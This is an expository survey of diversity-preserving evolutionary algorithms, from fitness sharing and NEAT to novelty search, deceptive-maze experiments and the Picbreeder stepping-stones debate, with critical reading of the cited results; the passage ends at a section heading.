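*The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Sudholt, 2018) compares several remedies on a function called TwoMax. A string's score is its number of ones or its number of zeros, whichever is larger, so the function has two equally high peaks, the string of all ones and the string of all zeros. The task is to find both. The basic algorithm mutates a random parent and replaces the worst member of the population with the child if the child is at least as good.

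Each hill is easy to climb, but a small population almost never finds both peaks. Copies of the first peak it finds fill the population, and a single mutation then has to flip every bit to reach the other. For 30 bits, that takes about 10⁴⁴ attempts. Rejecting exact duplicates hardly helps, because the population then fills with strings one bit away from the first peak.

Fitness sharing, which David Goldberg and Jon Richardson introduced in 1987, changes the score used for selection. It divides each candidate's fitness by a measure of how crowded its surroundings are:

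f′(x) = f(x) / Σ_y sh(x, y)

sh(x, y) = max{0, 1 − (d(x, y) / σ)^α}

The sum runs over the whole population, including x. The distance between two candidates is d, and those farther apart than σ don't affect each other. The exponent α determines how quickly the effect fades with distance. Suppose eight identical candidates each score 10 and two identical ones on a distant hill each score 6. After sharing, each of the eight has 10/8 = 1.25 and each of the two has 6/2 = 3, so selection now favours the lower hill. Selection favours neither hill when the number of candidates on each is proportional to its height.

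On TwoMax, sharing finds both peaks quickly with a population of only three. Even if all three start on the same hill, the lowest one eventually gains more by moving away from the others than by climbing. It moves back down, crosses the valley and climbs the other side. This result depends on measuring distance as the difference in the number of ones, and on setting σ to half the length of the string, the smallest value that separates the hills. On an unfamiliar problem, the designer wouldn't know how far apart the hills are. Sharing can also discard the best solution, because many copies of it reduce one another's scores until a slightly worse neighbour ranks higher.

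Clearing is a harsher version that keeps the full score of the best candidate (or the best few) within each radius and sets the others to zero. Because the others all have the same score, they wander at random and can cross a valley that would stop a hill-climber. Sudholt's guarantee for TwoMax requires a population of at least 225 for 30 bits with one winner per neighbourhood, though fewer may be enough in practice.

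Crowding changes which candidate a child replaces. In deterministic crowding without crossover, each child competes only with its own parent, so a good candidate can't spread through the population. Ten candidates become ten separate hill-climbers, and on TwoMax the chance that they all end up on the same hill is 1 in 512. The hierarchical Bayesian optimization algorithm applies the same principle by letting a new string replace only a similar one. But crowding keeps using evaluations on poor lineages, and a lineage that reaches a local optimum usually stays there.

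An island model divides the population into groups that evolve separately and occasionally send copies of selected candidates to their neighbours. Sudholt and Jörg Lässig designed a problem on which this exchange is essential. The algorithm must complete a string's blocks in order, collecting either leading ones or leading zeros in each. Both earn the same score at first, but the reward for zeros stops at a fixed limit, and by then it is very hard to switch. A single population makes the right choice about half the time in each block, so it completes 20 blocks about once in a million runs. With ten islands, at least one chooses correctly in any given block 99.9% of the time, and its migrants can replace the candidates stuck on the other islands. Isolated islands and a single large population both fail. The interval between migrations has to suit the problem, because constant exchange would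 make the islands act as a single population. Later systems for evolving computer programs also use islands.

### Protecting new designs

NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen introduced in 2002, evolves both the connections of a neural network and their weights. It starts with minimal networks and occasionally adds a node or a connection. A new part can be a stepping stone to a better network, but it usually lowers the score until evolution has adjusted its weights, and ordinary selection would remove it before then.

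NEAT therefore groups similar networks into species. Every new connection gets a permanent number, which lets the program match up the corresponding parts of two networks. The distance between them is

δ = (c₁E + c₂D) / N + c₃W

where E and D count the connections that only one of the two networks has (E those newer than anything in the other network, D the rest), N is the number of connections in the larger one, and W is the average difference between the weights of matching connections. The constants c₁, c₂ and c₃ set the importance of each term. Networks closer than a threshold belong to the same species.

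The program then divides each network's fitness by the number of networks in its species, which is a simple form of fitness sharing. As a result, a species receives offspring in proportion to its average fitness, whatever its size. If a species of 100 averages 50 points and a new species of five averages 45, the next generation of 105 contains about 55 networks from the first and 50 from the second. When Stanley and Miikkulainen removed speciation in a test of balancing two poles on a cart, NEAT needed about seven times as many evaluations and failed in a quarter of the runs.

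Gregory Hornby's age-layered population structure, from 2006, protects new candidates by separating the population into layers by age. A candidate's age reflects how long its oldest genetic material has been evolving, so a child inherits the age of its older parent. Candidates compete only within their own layer, and when they exceed its age limit they must win a place in the next one. At regular intervals, the program refills the bottom layer with random candidates. This resembles restarting the search, except that the old population keeps evolving and the new candidates don't have to compete with it until they have had time to improve.

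### Selecting for evenly spread scores

Hutter's *Fitness Uniform Selection to Preserve Genetic Diversity* proposes a different way to choose parents, which favors candidates with rare scores, whether high or low. The algorithm draws a target score at random between the lowest and highest in the population, then picks the candidate whose score is closest to it. Suppose 98 candidates score 50, one scores 60 and one scores 10. The top candidate becomes the parent in 10% of draws, the bottom one in 40%, and one of the other 98 in the remaining 50%.

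This helps on the two-coordinate problem in *Fitness Uniform Optimization*, where most of the space scores 3 but the route to the best square passes through scores of 1 and 2. Once the population contains candidates with one coordinate right, the search often picks them as parents because their scores are rare. For a square of side 0.01, it then needs a few hundred attempts, whereas redrawing both coordinates together takes roughly ten thousand.

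But different solutions can have the same score, so favoring rare scores does not always preserve different solutions. On TwoMax, a string with 25 ones out of 30 scores the same as a string with 25 zeros, although they are on opposite hills. Sudholt considers a related rule that allows only one candidate per score. Candidates on the two hills then compete for the same places, and those on the hill whose peak is reached first usually drive out the others. The expected time to find both peaks grows exponentially with the length of the string.

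### Rewarding easier tasks first

In evolutionary robotics, which uses evolutionary algorithms to design robots or their controllers, another remedy is to reward an easy task first and harder ones later. Michiel van de Panne and Alexis Lamouret (1995) evolved walking in simulated figures by first holding them upright with an artificial external force and then removing it. Faustino Gomez and Miikkulainen (1997) evolved controllers that chase prey, beginning with easy prey and gradually making it harder to catch. These controllers behaved in more effective and more general ways than those evolved for the final task from the start, which tended to follow mechanical routines such as moving back and forth.

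To plan these stages, the designer has to know which intermediate skills lead to the goal and when the population is ready for the next one. With the Chinese finger trap, the first stage would have to reward pushing the fingers together, but anyone who knew that would already have solved the puzzle. Lehman and Stanley argue that for ambitious goals it may be impossible to identify the stepping stones in advance. A poorly chosen stage can also cause premature convergence, since selection may fill the population with specialists in the easy task before the harder one begins. Gomez and Miikkulainen dealt with this by evolving modifications to the best earlier solution, so that even a converged population could adapt.

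### Different genomes, same behaviour

Genetic distance is a poor guide to behaviour in neural networks, an objection Lehman and Stanley make to diversity methods in general. Renumbering a network's hidden nodes, along with their connections, changes the genome but not what the network computes. Ten hidden nodes can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. A method that compares weights position by position could fill a population with these versions and count it as diverse, even if they all drove a robot into the same wall. NEAT's numbering avoids some of this duplication, but two networks with different structures can still steer a robot along the same path. Conversely, changing one weight may make a robot turn left instead of right at the first junction.

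Mouret and Doncieux (2012), in *Encouraging Behavioral Diversity in Evolutionary Robotics*, tested the alternative of rewarding differences in robots' behaviour. They compared the main published methods on three tasks (getting through a deceptive maze, seeking lights and collecting balls), each with two kinds of genome. Encouraging diverse behaviour substantially improved the search on every task and with both kinds of genome.

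The most efficient methods treated performance and behavioural difference as separate objectives. Each controller x has its ordinary fitness f(x) and its average distance from the behaviour of the others:

D(x) = (1/N) Σ_y d(x, y)

Selection favours controllers that no other controller beats on both score and behavioural difference. A low-scoring controller can therefore survive if it behaves unusually, and the designer doesn't have to decide how to weigh difference against score.

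The designer has to choose the distance d. A task-specific distance might compare where the balls end up. A more general one records each robot's sensors and motors over time as a string of zeros and ones and counts the positions where two robots' strings differ (the Hamming distance). Mouret and Doncieux found the general measure at least as efficient as the task-specific ones, which suggests that a designer doesn't need to know in advance which behaviours matter. But *Behavioral Diversity with Multiple Behavioral Distances* reports that performance still depends on the measure. It proposes using several at once, either by averaging them or by switching between them at random. Switching takes less computation.

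Mouret and Doncieux describe evolutionary robotics as particularly prone to premature convergence, partly because its fitness functions reward only success at the task, not how the robot achieves it. Encouraging behavioural diversity may help less where genetic distance already reflects the differences that matter. On TwoMax, for example, the number of ones in a string shows which hill it is on, so measuring anything else about its behaviour would add nothing.

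Ordinary diversity maintenance is usually enough when a fair share of random starting points lead uphill to a good solution, as on TwoMax, or when different candidates hold different parts of the solution and crossover can combine them. It also suits problems whose best solution moves over time, because some member of a varied population may already be near the new peak. It is much less useful when nearly every uphill path leads to the wrong place. On the ten five-bit traps, even if crowding kept a thousand separate lineages going, almost certainly none would have started where hill climbing could reach the best solution.

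## Novelty search, from 2008

Most methods for keeping a population varied still favour candidates that score well on the objective. Novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley introduced in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008), selects only for new behaviour. It uses the objective only to check whether a candidate has solved the task.

The idea came from artificial life, a field in which researchers simulate evolving creatures that have no goal except to survive and reproduce. Some biologists argue that selection isn't the main reason organisms became more complex, and that strong selection can even remove lineages that would have led to greater complexity. Lehman and Stanley call this view controversial, but they took from it the idea that a search could simply accumulate new forms, any of which might be a stepping stone.

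In a maze, for example, the first robots will probably run into a wall. Novelty search rewards a robot that runs into a different wall, even one farther from the goal. Once robots have hit most of the nearby walls, a robot can do something new only by steering past them. Eventually one may reach the goal, even though the goal plays no part in selection.

### The algorithm

The designer chooses a behaviour descriptor and a way to measure the distance between two descriptors. The program then repeats four steps:

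1. It runs each new candidate and records the candidate's descriptor.
2. It calculates the candidate's novelty, which is the average distance to its k nearest neighbours in the current population and the archive.
3. It adds the candidate to the archive if the novelty exceeds a threshold, ρ_min.
4. It picks parents by novelty and makes new candidates from them by mutation and crossover.

The novelty of candidate x is

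ρ(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ dist(x, μᵢ)

where μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour and the sum runs from 1 to k. Any evolutionary algorithm can use this number in place of fitness.

Suppose a robot has to reach a goal at (10, 0), but a wall blocks the direct route just beyond (8, 0). The descriptor is the place where the robot stops, k is 2, and the archive already holds (0, 0), (4, 0) and (8, 0). Four new robots stop at these places:

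| Robot | Stops at | Distance to goal | Distances to two nearest neighbours | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (8, 0) | 2.0 | 0 and 1 | 0.5 |
| B | (7, 0) | 3.0 | 1 and 1 | 1.0 |
| C | (4, 4) | 7.2 | 4 and 5 | 4.5 |
| D | (0, 7) | 12.2 | 5 and 7 | 6.0 |

A search that rewards closeness to the goal would rank A first and D last, while novelty search ranks them in the opposite order. With a threshold of 5, only D enters the archive. If another robot later stops at (0, 7), its novelty will be at most 3.5, because D is now a neighbour at distance 0 and (0, 0) is 7 away. A behaviour therefore loses its reward once the search has found it, so the search has no fixed peak to get stuck on.

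The threshold usually changes during a run. *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* (Kistemaker and Whiteson, 2011) describes a rule that raises the threshold by a fixed fraction when too many candidates have recently entered the archive and lowers it when too few have.

Researchers disagree about what the archive does. Lehman and Stanley say it keeps the search from backtracking the way a random walk does. *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search* argues that this explanation is incomplete, because backtracking is often useful and the archive can even make it possible. On that account, an important effect of the archive is to correct biases in exploration, which arise when the distance measure is poor or when equal changes to a genome produce very unequal changes in behaviour.

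### The maze experiments

Lehman and Stanley tested the method on simulated robots in two mazes. A neural network controlled each robot, using readings from six rangefinders, which measured the distance to the nearest obstacle, and four sensors that indicated the direction of the goal. The network's two outputs turned the robot and drove it forward or back. Both mazes had dead ends close to the goal, and in the harder one a robot had to move much farther from the goal before it could reach it.

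They evolved the networks with NEAT, which starts with minimal networks and protects new designs by grouping networks into species, and changed only how robots were selected. One version rewarded robots for how close they finished to the goal, measured in a straight line. Another rewarded novelty, with the robot's final position as its descriptor and k set to 15. A third gave every robot a random score. They ran each version 40 times per maze, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run, and counted a maze as solved if a robot finished within five units of the goal.

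| Selection | Medium maze solved | Average evaluations, medium maze | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 |
| Fitness | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | – | 4 of 40 |

On the hard maze, the successful novelty runs took 35,109 evaluations on average. Selecting for fitness worked no better than selecting at random. The fitness-based search failed even though NEAT maintains diversity through fitness sharing within species.

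The objective failed because straight-line distance ignores walls. A designer with a map could have measured distance along the corridors and removed most of the deception. The experiment therefore shows that a plausible objective can be worthless as a guide, but not that every objective for this task would be worthless. Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is "better" than searching for an objective.

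Novelty search also found simpler networks. On the medium maze, its solutions had 24.6 connections on average, compared with 66.7 for fitness-based search. Run length may explain part of the difference, since NEAT keeps adding connections during a run.

### Changing the maze and the descriptor

Lehman and Stanley then varied the hard maze and the descriptor to find out what the method depends on. When they removed two of the outer walls, novelty search lost almost all of its advantage. It solved this version in 5 of 100 runs and the fitness-based search in 2, which isn't a significant difference. In the enclosed maze, robots had to learn to avoid walls to reach new places. Now they could leave the maze and travel across empty ground, where every slightly different heading led to a new final position, so they could keep reaching new places without learning anything about the maze.

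They also tried fitness itself as the descriptor, so that two robots counted as alike if they finished at the same distance from the goal. This is close to Hutter's fitness uniform selection, which favours rare scores. Search with this descriptor solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs. Once robots had filled a dead end, a robot on the correct route at the same distance from the goal no longer counted as novel.

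Lehman and Stanley report 3 successful fitness-based runs out of 40 in their main results, but 4 when they discuss this test. With either number, the difference from 11 is significant at the 5% level on their one-tailed test. On a two-tailed test, it would be significant with 3 successes (p ≈ 0.04) but not with 4 (p ≈ 0.08).

Making the descriptor coarser did surprisingly little harm. Lehman and Stanley laid a grid over the maze and treated all robots that finished in the same square as identical. They tried 24 grids, from two by two squares to about 17 million by 17 million, with 40 runs each. Only four of the 960 runs failed to solve the maze within 500,000 evaluations. The worst grid, four by four, took 117,107 evaluations on average, about three times the usual number. A square groups only robots that finish near one another, unlike the circles around the goal, so robots that finished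 far apart still counted as different.

A much more detailed descriptor did little harm either. When they recorded the robot's position 200 times during its run, for a descriptor of 400 numbers, novelty search still solved the maze reliably and needed about as many evaluations as before. They suggest that NEAT helps because it starts with small networks that can produce only fairly simple paths, so the search tries those before chaotic ones.

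Limiting the archive to 250 entries, with each new one overwriting the oldest, made no significant difference. All 40 runs succeeded, in 38,324 evaluations on average. The limit reduces computing time, because every novelty calculation searches the archive for neighbours.

### Novelty with minimal criteria

An obvious fix for the unenclosed maze is to stop rewarding behaviour unrelated to the task. In 2010 Lehman and Stanley introduced minimal criteria novelty search, which sets a candidate's novelty to zero unless it meets a basic requirement. In the unenclosed maze, the requirement could be to finish inside the original boundary. They took the idea from nature, where all organisms have to reproduce but do so by living in very different ways. According to Kistemaker and Whiteson, Lehman and Stanley showed that the method can speed up the search by shrinking the space of behaviours.

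The designer has to know enough to set the requirement well. If no candidate in the first population meets it, every candidate has a novelty score of zero, and the program selects parents at random until a candidate meets the requirement. If the requirement is too close to the objective, the search becomes deceptive again. For example, a rule that robots must finish within a certain distance of the goal could exclude the detour needed to solve the hard maze.

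### Walking robots

A maze suits novelty search well because its walls limit where a robot can go, so Lehman and Stanley also tested the method on a two-legged robot in a three-dimensional physics simulation. The robot's network controlled six joint movements using only two inputs, which indicated whether each foot was touching the ground. The robot had 15 simulated seconds to walk as far as possible, and the run ended early if it fell. Other researchers usually make this task easier by imposing symmetry or a regular rhythm on the legs, but Lehman and Stanley did neither.

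The fitness-based search rewarded the square of the distance travelled. The novelty search recorded the robot's position every second, so that it could distinguish two gaits that ended in the same place. Over 50 runs, the results were:

| | Novelty | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance | 4.04 m | 2.88 m |
| Standard deviation | 2.57 m | 1.04 m |
| Longest distance | 13.7 m | 6.8 m |
| Average connections in the best networks | 87.5 | 272.9 |

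Only three of the 50 fitness-based runs got past four metres, roughly the average for novelty search. More than 40% of the fitness-based runs settled on gaits of fewer than four steps, such as a lunge, whereas 80% of the novelty runs found a repeating stride. A robot that starts to swing its legs rhythmically will usually fall at first, so a search that selects for distance discards the beginnings of a stride.

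The advantage was smaller here than in the hard maze, and results varied widely between novelty runs. An average of four metres in 15 seconds is still poor walking. Novelty search doesn't reward refining a gait once it has found one, so Lehman and Stanley suggest using an ordinary objective to improve its best results. They also cite Jean-Baptiste Mouret's replication of the maze experiment, in which novelty alone found solutions fastest but novelty combined with fitness found more exact ones.

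### Evolving networks that learn

Evolution can also produce networks that change during their lifetime, for example by remembering where they last found a reward. In *How Novelty Search Escapes The Deceptive Trap Of Learning To Learn*, Risi, Vanderbleek and colleagues (2009) argue that evolving such networks is an especially deceptive objective. At first, a fixed habit raises the score more easily than the beginnings of an ability to learn, so selection favours the habit.

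The test was a T-maze, where a robot goes down a corridor and turns left or right. Such a task can mislead a search. Suppose a robot has ten trials. The left arm contains a reward of 1 and the right arm 0.1, and the rewards swap places after the fifth trial.

| Strategy | Large rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Always turn left | 5 | 5.5 |
| Change arms after a large reward | 2 | 2.8 |
| Change arms after a small reward | 9 | 9.1 |

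The robot that changes arms after a large reward has the memory it needs, and only its reaction is wrong. A small change might make it the best of the three robots, but a search that selects for total reward would discard it in favour of the one that always turns left. If the descriptor records each robot's choices, this robot's unusual pattern of choices makes it novel.

Risi and colleagues found that novelty search significantly outperformed fitness-based search on a task whose deceptiveness they could adjust. *Overcoming Deception in Evolution of Cognitive Behaviors* (2014) extended the comparison to three versions of the T-maze, which required robots to communicate, remember or learn. Selection for fitness often settled on simple behaviour that did none of these, whereas novelty search often produced the required ability. These results are evidence that novelty search can help with more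 than maze navigation, although the T-maze is small and allows few behaviours.

### Does a good descriptor give away the goal?

Novelty search ignores the objective, but the person who chooses the descriptor usually knows it. In the maze, the robot had to reach a particular location, and the descriptor was its final location. A descriptor that counted the robot's turns would probably have worked much worse.

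The walking experiment strengthens this objection. To match the fitness function, Lehman and Stanley squared each robot's displacement along each axis, then compared two robots by squaring the difference between those values. For a single measurement along one axis, the difference between stopping at 0 and at 1 metre is (1 − 0)² = 1, while the difference between 3 and 4 metres is (16 − 9)² = 49. So two robots that had walked far could count as very different even if they finished close together. Selection did not explicitly reward distance, but this measure gave extra novelty to robots that travelled farther.

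Kistemaker and Whiteson studied what makes a descriptor good. In their view, two candidates should count as alike if their descendants have similar prospects. They begin with the probability that candidate x has a descendant y after K generations of mutation:

D_K(x, y) = Σ_z D_{K−1}(x, z) · Pr(y | z)

Here z is any candidate that could be the parent of y. Adding up these probabilities over all descendants with a given fitness shows how likely x is to lead to that fitness. A descriptor wastes search effort if it separates candidates with the same prospects, and it hides stepping stones if it groups candidates whose prospects are very different.

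They tested this on a grid of 100 by 100 points, where the search started in one corner and had to reach the opposite one. With position as the descriptor, novelty search took 63,440 evaluations on average. They then folded the grid along the diagonal from the start to the goal, so that each point had the same descriptor as its mirror image. Both points in a mirrored pair are equally likely to lead to the goal, and the average fell to 27,427. Folding the grid along the other diagonal produced a behaviour space of the same size, but gave the goal the same descriptor as the start. Only 6 of 70 runs then succeeded, even with two million evaluations each.

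Lehman and Stanley describe novelty search as immune to deception because it ignores the objective. The second fold shows that a descriptor can still mislead it. A candidate that crosses the middle of the grid seems to be returning to places the search has already visited, so the search stops rewarding it just as it gets closer to the goal.

Irrelevant measurements also hurt the search. Kistemaker and Whiteson gave each candidate extra points that moved around the grid but had no effect on the task. When the descriptor included two of these points along with the relevant one, 21 of 70 runs failed, and with three of them 29 failed. The 400-number descriptor in the maze did no such harm, which they attribute to the strong correlation between a robot's successive positions in the hard maze, so that most of the 400 numbers add little. Eight positions worked about as well as one in that maze,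 but in the medium maze, where the correlation was weaker, one position worked better than eight.

The formula also works less well with many independent measurements, because nearest neighbours become less informative. For random points in a unit cube, the standard deviation of the squared distance between two points is 84% of the average in two dimensions but only 6% in 400, so almost all points in 400 dimensions are about equally novel. *BR-NS* (2021), which proposes a version of novelty search without an archive, also treats the reliance on nearest neighbours as a problem for more complex tasks.

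Results from a star-shaped maze with many narrow corridors didn't fit Kistemaker and Whiteson's account. Eight positions worked much better than one there, although the correlation was only slightly higher than in the medium maze. Many robots got stuck in the same corridors after taking different routes, and those routes may have mattered for what their descendants could do. Even experts would have struggled to predict this. Kistemaker and Whiteson conclude that finding a good descriptor may be as hard as solving the original problem, and they consider it ironic that a method designed to ignore fitness needs knowledge so closely related to fitness.

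However, a descriptor requires less knowledge from the designer than a shaped objective does. As they also point out, the designer only has to know which features of behaviour affect success, not how. For the Chinese finger trap, a designer could record the position of the fingers without knowing that they have to move together first. The maze results support this. With the robot's final position as the descriptor, 39 runs solved the hard maze, but only 11 did with its distance from the goal, even though distance reveals more about where the goal is. A good descriptor does carry information about the task, but final position did better here because it kept the stepping stones distinct.

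### Novelty search as uniform sampling

In *Novelty search* (2019), Stephane Doncieux, Alban Laflaquière and Alexandre Coninx argue on theoretical grounds that the algorithm behaves in the long run like a uniform random search among behaviours. A program can't sample behaviours directly. It can only choose genomes, and the relationship between genomes and behaviours is complicated. Random genomes may nearly all produce the same few behaviours, such as driving into the nearest wall. Novelty search counteracts this by rewarding rare behaviours, until it samples all the behaviours within reach about equally often. Doncieux and colleagues checked that this model was consistent with a standard novelty search experiment.

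If they are right, the chance of success depends on the share p of possible behaviours that would solve the task, and uniform sampling needs 1/p attempts on average. Suppose each measurement in a descriptor has ten distinguishable values and only one combination is right. Two independent measurements then require about 100 attempts, and ten require about 10 billion. Removing the maze's outer walls makes p tiny, while a coarse grid leaves it large. The 400-number descriptor is also less puzzling, because a robot can't jump from place to place, so most combinations of 200 positions are impossible.

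The account can also explain a negative result. Cuccu and Gomez (2011), in *When Novelty Is Not Enough*, objected that earlier studies had used only problems with a limited number of different solutions. On a task with a much larger solution space, they found that selecting for novelty alone had no advantage over selecting for fitness. In such a space, uniform sampling would spread the search over a huge number of irrelevant behaviours. They did find that novelty helped keep a fitness-based search diverse, which improved its performance.

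Uniform sampling can't be the whole explanation, because it describes only where the search ends up. Even if the goal had occupied just a thousandth of the hard maze, uniform sampling would have needed about 1,000 attempts, while novelty search took about 35,000. Most of those attempts probably went into producing robots that could reach the distant parts of the maze.

Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020) suggest that novelty search also favours evolvable candidates, meaning those whose offspring behave in many different ways. Early in the search, this happens because such candidates spread into empty regions and leave many descendants there. They propose that the pressure continues after the search has reached the limits of the behaviour space. Two networks that stop at the same place have the same novelty, but the one with more varied offspring is more likely to have a novel child. The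 search could therefore sample behaviours evenly while still favouring networks with more varied offspring.

### Deceptive mazes in 2026

Deceptive mazes are still a standard test. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery*, ran searches on two related tasks at the same time. The tasks had different starting points, different goals or entirely different mazes. A neural network again controlled the robot, and the robot's final position was the descriptor.

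Their method adds two links between the searches. One is transfer, in which the program sometimes tests a network from one task on the other. It does this more often if such networks have recently added new behaviours to the other task's archive. The other is repulsion, which moves new networks away from regions that either search has explored recently. For each weight x in a new network, the program takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of that weight among recent entries in a task's archive, and then shifts x by

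η · exp(−δ²/2) · sgn(δ) · σ, with δ = (x − μ) / σ

The function sgn gives the direction away from the mean, and η sets the step size. The shift is largest near the mean and almost disappears a few standard deviations away. The program adds up the shifts for both tasks.

Liu and colleagues compared this with ordinary novelty search and with two quality-diversity algorithms, MAP-Elites and CMA-ME, which also used the robot's straight-line distance from the goal. They tested every method ten times on each of six tasks, which gives 60 attempts per method:

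| Method | Attempts that reached the goal | Lowest and highest result on one task |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ME | 6 of 60 | 0 and 4 of 10 |
| MAP-Elites | 7 of 60 | 0 and 3 of 10 |
| Novelty search | 30 of 60 | 1 and 8 of 10 |
| With fixed transfer | 44 of 60 | 4 and 9 of 10 |
| With fixed transfer and repulsion | 58 of 60 | 9 and 10 of 10 |
| With adaptive transfer and repulsion | 59 of 60 | 9 and 10 of 10 |

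Novelty search again did better than methods that also used a deceptive distance, but it failed in half its attempts, so its near-perfect record on the hard maze in 2011 evidently doesn't extend to every small, enclosed maze.

Most of the improvement came from transfer and repulsion, while adapting the rate of transfer added only one success. The gain from repulsion is unexpected because repulsion acts on the networks' weights, and genetic distance is often a poor guide to behaviour. Since each search also moves away from its own recent networks, repulsion might help even with only one task. Liu and colleagues didn't test repulsion on a single task, so we can't tell from their results how much of the gain depends on running two searches together.

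## Do stepping stones resemble the goal?

The success of novelty search in deceptive mazes led its inventors to a much broader claim. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, argue that most ambitious objectives "do not illuminate a path to themselves". Their book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015) extends the argument from algorithms to education and scientific research. It runs roughly as follows:

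1. A search can reach an ambitious goal only by way of stepping stones.
2. Those stepping stones usually don't resemble the goal, so nobody can pick them out in advance.
3. An objective rewards candidates for resembling the goal.
4. A search that follows the objective will therefore tend to discard the stepping stones and get stuck.

Lehman and Stanley point out that humans bear little resemblance to their flatworm ancestors. A breeder trying to produce humans by keeping only the most human-looking flatworms would probably have made little progress. Similarly, the engineers who developed vacuum tubes weren't trying to build computers, though the first electronic computers depended on them. Lehman and Stanley expect the problem to get worse as goals become more ambitious. They suggest that a search can either aim at a specific, fairly modest target or discover many interesting things that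 nobody asked for.

The third premise is too simple. Many objectives measure performance, such as how far a robot walks, without comparing it to a finished solution. The argument requires that stepping stones score worse than their rivals, which is different from looking unlike the goal. Resemblance also depends on what one measures. A flatworm has left-right symmetry and a simple brain, so a score that counted such features would rate it as more similar to a human than a jellyfish is. The claim has also softened over time. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019), which Lehman and Stanley co-wrote, states only that stepping stones "may" not increasingly resemble the final solution.

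### Picbreeder and the skull

Much of the evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website that Stanley and his students created for breeding images. A visitor saw 15 images and chose the most appealing ones, which the program mutated and crossed to make a new generation. Visitors could publish an image, and others could continue breeding from it. The site as a whole had no goal, yet people found images that resembled butterflies, cars, dolphins and faces.

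A small neural network called a compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN, draws each image. For each pixel, it takes the coordinates x and y and the distance from the centre, and outputs a brightness or colour. Its nodes compute functions such as sines and Gaussians, which make regular patterns easy to produce. For example, a Gaussian of x has the same value at x and −x, so any pattern built on it alone is symmetrical. NEAT evolves these networks, starting with one hidden node and five connections.

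*On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (Woolley and Stanley, 2011) traces the ancestry of Picbreeder's best-known image, a skull. The skull took 74 generations to evolve, counted across all the users who contributed. Its ancestors include images that look like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and the users who chose them weren't looking for a skull. The crucial feature these images passed on may have been symmetry, which users liked for its own sake.

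Resemblance did matter near the end. *Accelerating Evolutionary Design Exploration with Predictive and Generative Models* (Gaier, 2020) reports that once someone had found an image with vague facial features, users bred a huge variety of faces from it, including the skull. It describes this as typical of the site, where people wandered until they recognised something and then deliberately sharpened the likeness. The lineage therefore supports the argument for the early stages of a search, but an objective seems to have been useful in the last stage.

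### Breeding the same images on purpose

Woolley and Stanley took six Picbreeder images and tried to evolve them again, this time as targets. They used the same software and the same kind of network, but replaced the human with a score for similarity to the target. The score compared the brightness of each pixel and the differences between neighbouring pixels. If c is a feature of the candidate and t the matching feature of the target, then

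err = average of (1 − e^(−5|c − t|))

fitness = 1 − err²

A run succeeded if its fitness exceeded 0.75. Woolley and Stanley say this means an average error of 5.75%, but that figure matches the fitness formula only if the square is left out. With the square included, an image whose features were all off by almost 14% would pass, so the test was fairly lenient.

Each run had a population of 150 and up to 30,000 generations, or 4.5 million images. The 74 generations behind the original skull contained only about 1,110. Woolley and Stanley made 20 runs per target. In this table, the figures for the original Picbreeder images are in brackets:

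| Target | Successful runs | Average generations | Functions in network | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 14 of 20 | 3,774 (1) | 19.5 (6) | 23.4 (5) |
| Crescent | 11 of 20 | 3,500 (12) | 20.3 (7) | 26.4 (7) |
| Eye | 1 of 20 | 4,840 (12) | 18 (10) | 24 (16) |
| Warp | 0 of 20 | – (5) | – (9) | – (12) |
| Butterfly | 0 of 20 | – (90) | – (25) | – (75) |
| Skull | 0 of 20 | – (74) | – (23) | – (57) |

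Even the successful runs produced much larger networks than the originals. Woolley and Stanley explain that the score rewards any improvement that brings a small patch of the image closer to the target, and each such improvement adds a little structure to the network. The final network produces roughly the right picture but lacks the regularities that made the original compact.

Dissimilar stepping stones don't explain all of these results. The Simple image came from Picbreeder's first generation, so finding it required no stepping stones, yet six runs missed it. When Woolley and Stanley supplied the correct network structure and let evolution adjust only the five weights, 19 of 20 runs succeeded. The difficulty with this target must therefore lie largely in how the search builds a network. No run matched the Warp, even though it had taken only five generations and had a smaller network than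 the Eye.

The failed runs also produced networks with fewer connections. The original skull network has 57, while the best networks from the ten skull runs that Woolley and Stanley illustrate have 22 to 29. The search may have failed to produce a skull because its networks never became complex enough. The cause could be the objective, which doesn't reward structure that isn't useful yet, or the settings for the automated runs.

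### Taste and hindsight

Picbreeder's users shared no goal, but they favoured images that were attractive or reminded them of something, so every step of the search selected for something people valued. When Woolley and Stanley automated the search, they therefore changed two things at once by introducing a target image and replacing human judgement with a comparison of pixels.

They reply that people who come to Picbreeder with a particular image in mind often find it frustrating, and that re-evolving the skull from scratch is virtually impossible even for a human. This is the right comparison because a human is the judge in both cases and only the goal differs. However, they give no success rates for such attempts.

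Gaier expects that novelty search alone, with neither a goal nor human taste to guide it, would not produce a similar image, because the space of possible images is practically unlimited. If so, the absence of a target can't alone explain Picbreeder's success. *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones* (2017) argues that adding fitness to a search for novelty helps it find useful stepping stones, on the assumption that useful stepping stones are often the best solutions of their kind. Picbreeder's users may have similarly selected for quality by publishing the images they thought were good.

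A further problem is that Woolley and Stanley chose the skull after someone had found it, and then tested whether another search could find that particular image. Suppose that an undirected attempt has a 1 in 20,000 chance of producing any given recognisable image, that 10,000 such images are within reach, and that no attempt produces more than one. Half of the attempts would produce something recognisable, but only one in 20,000 would produce the skull. A directed search that succeeded 1% of the time would find the skull 200 times as often, but would still have an 82% chance of failing 20 times in a row.

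Woolley and Stanley accept that Picbreeder produced the skull only once, and note that nature has never evolved the same organism twice in separate lineages. They think Picbreeder's real achievement is that it keeps producing interesting images, and suggest judging algorithms by the variety of their discoveries. That standard is reasonable for someone who would be happy with any good image, but it doesn't help someone who needs a skull, and the original argument was about how to reach goals.

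### Was the score to blame?

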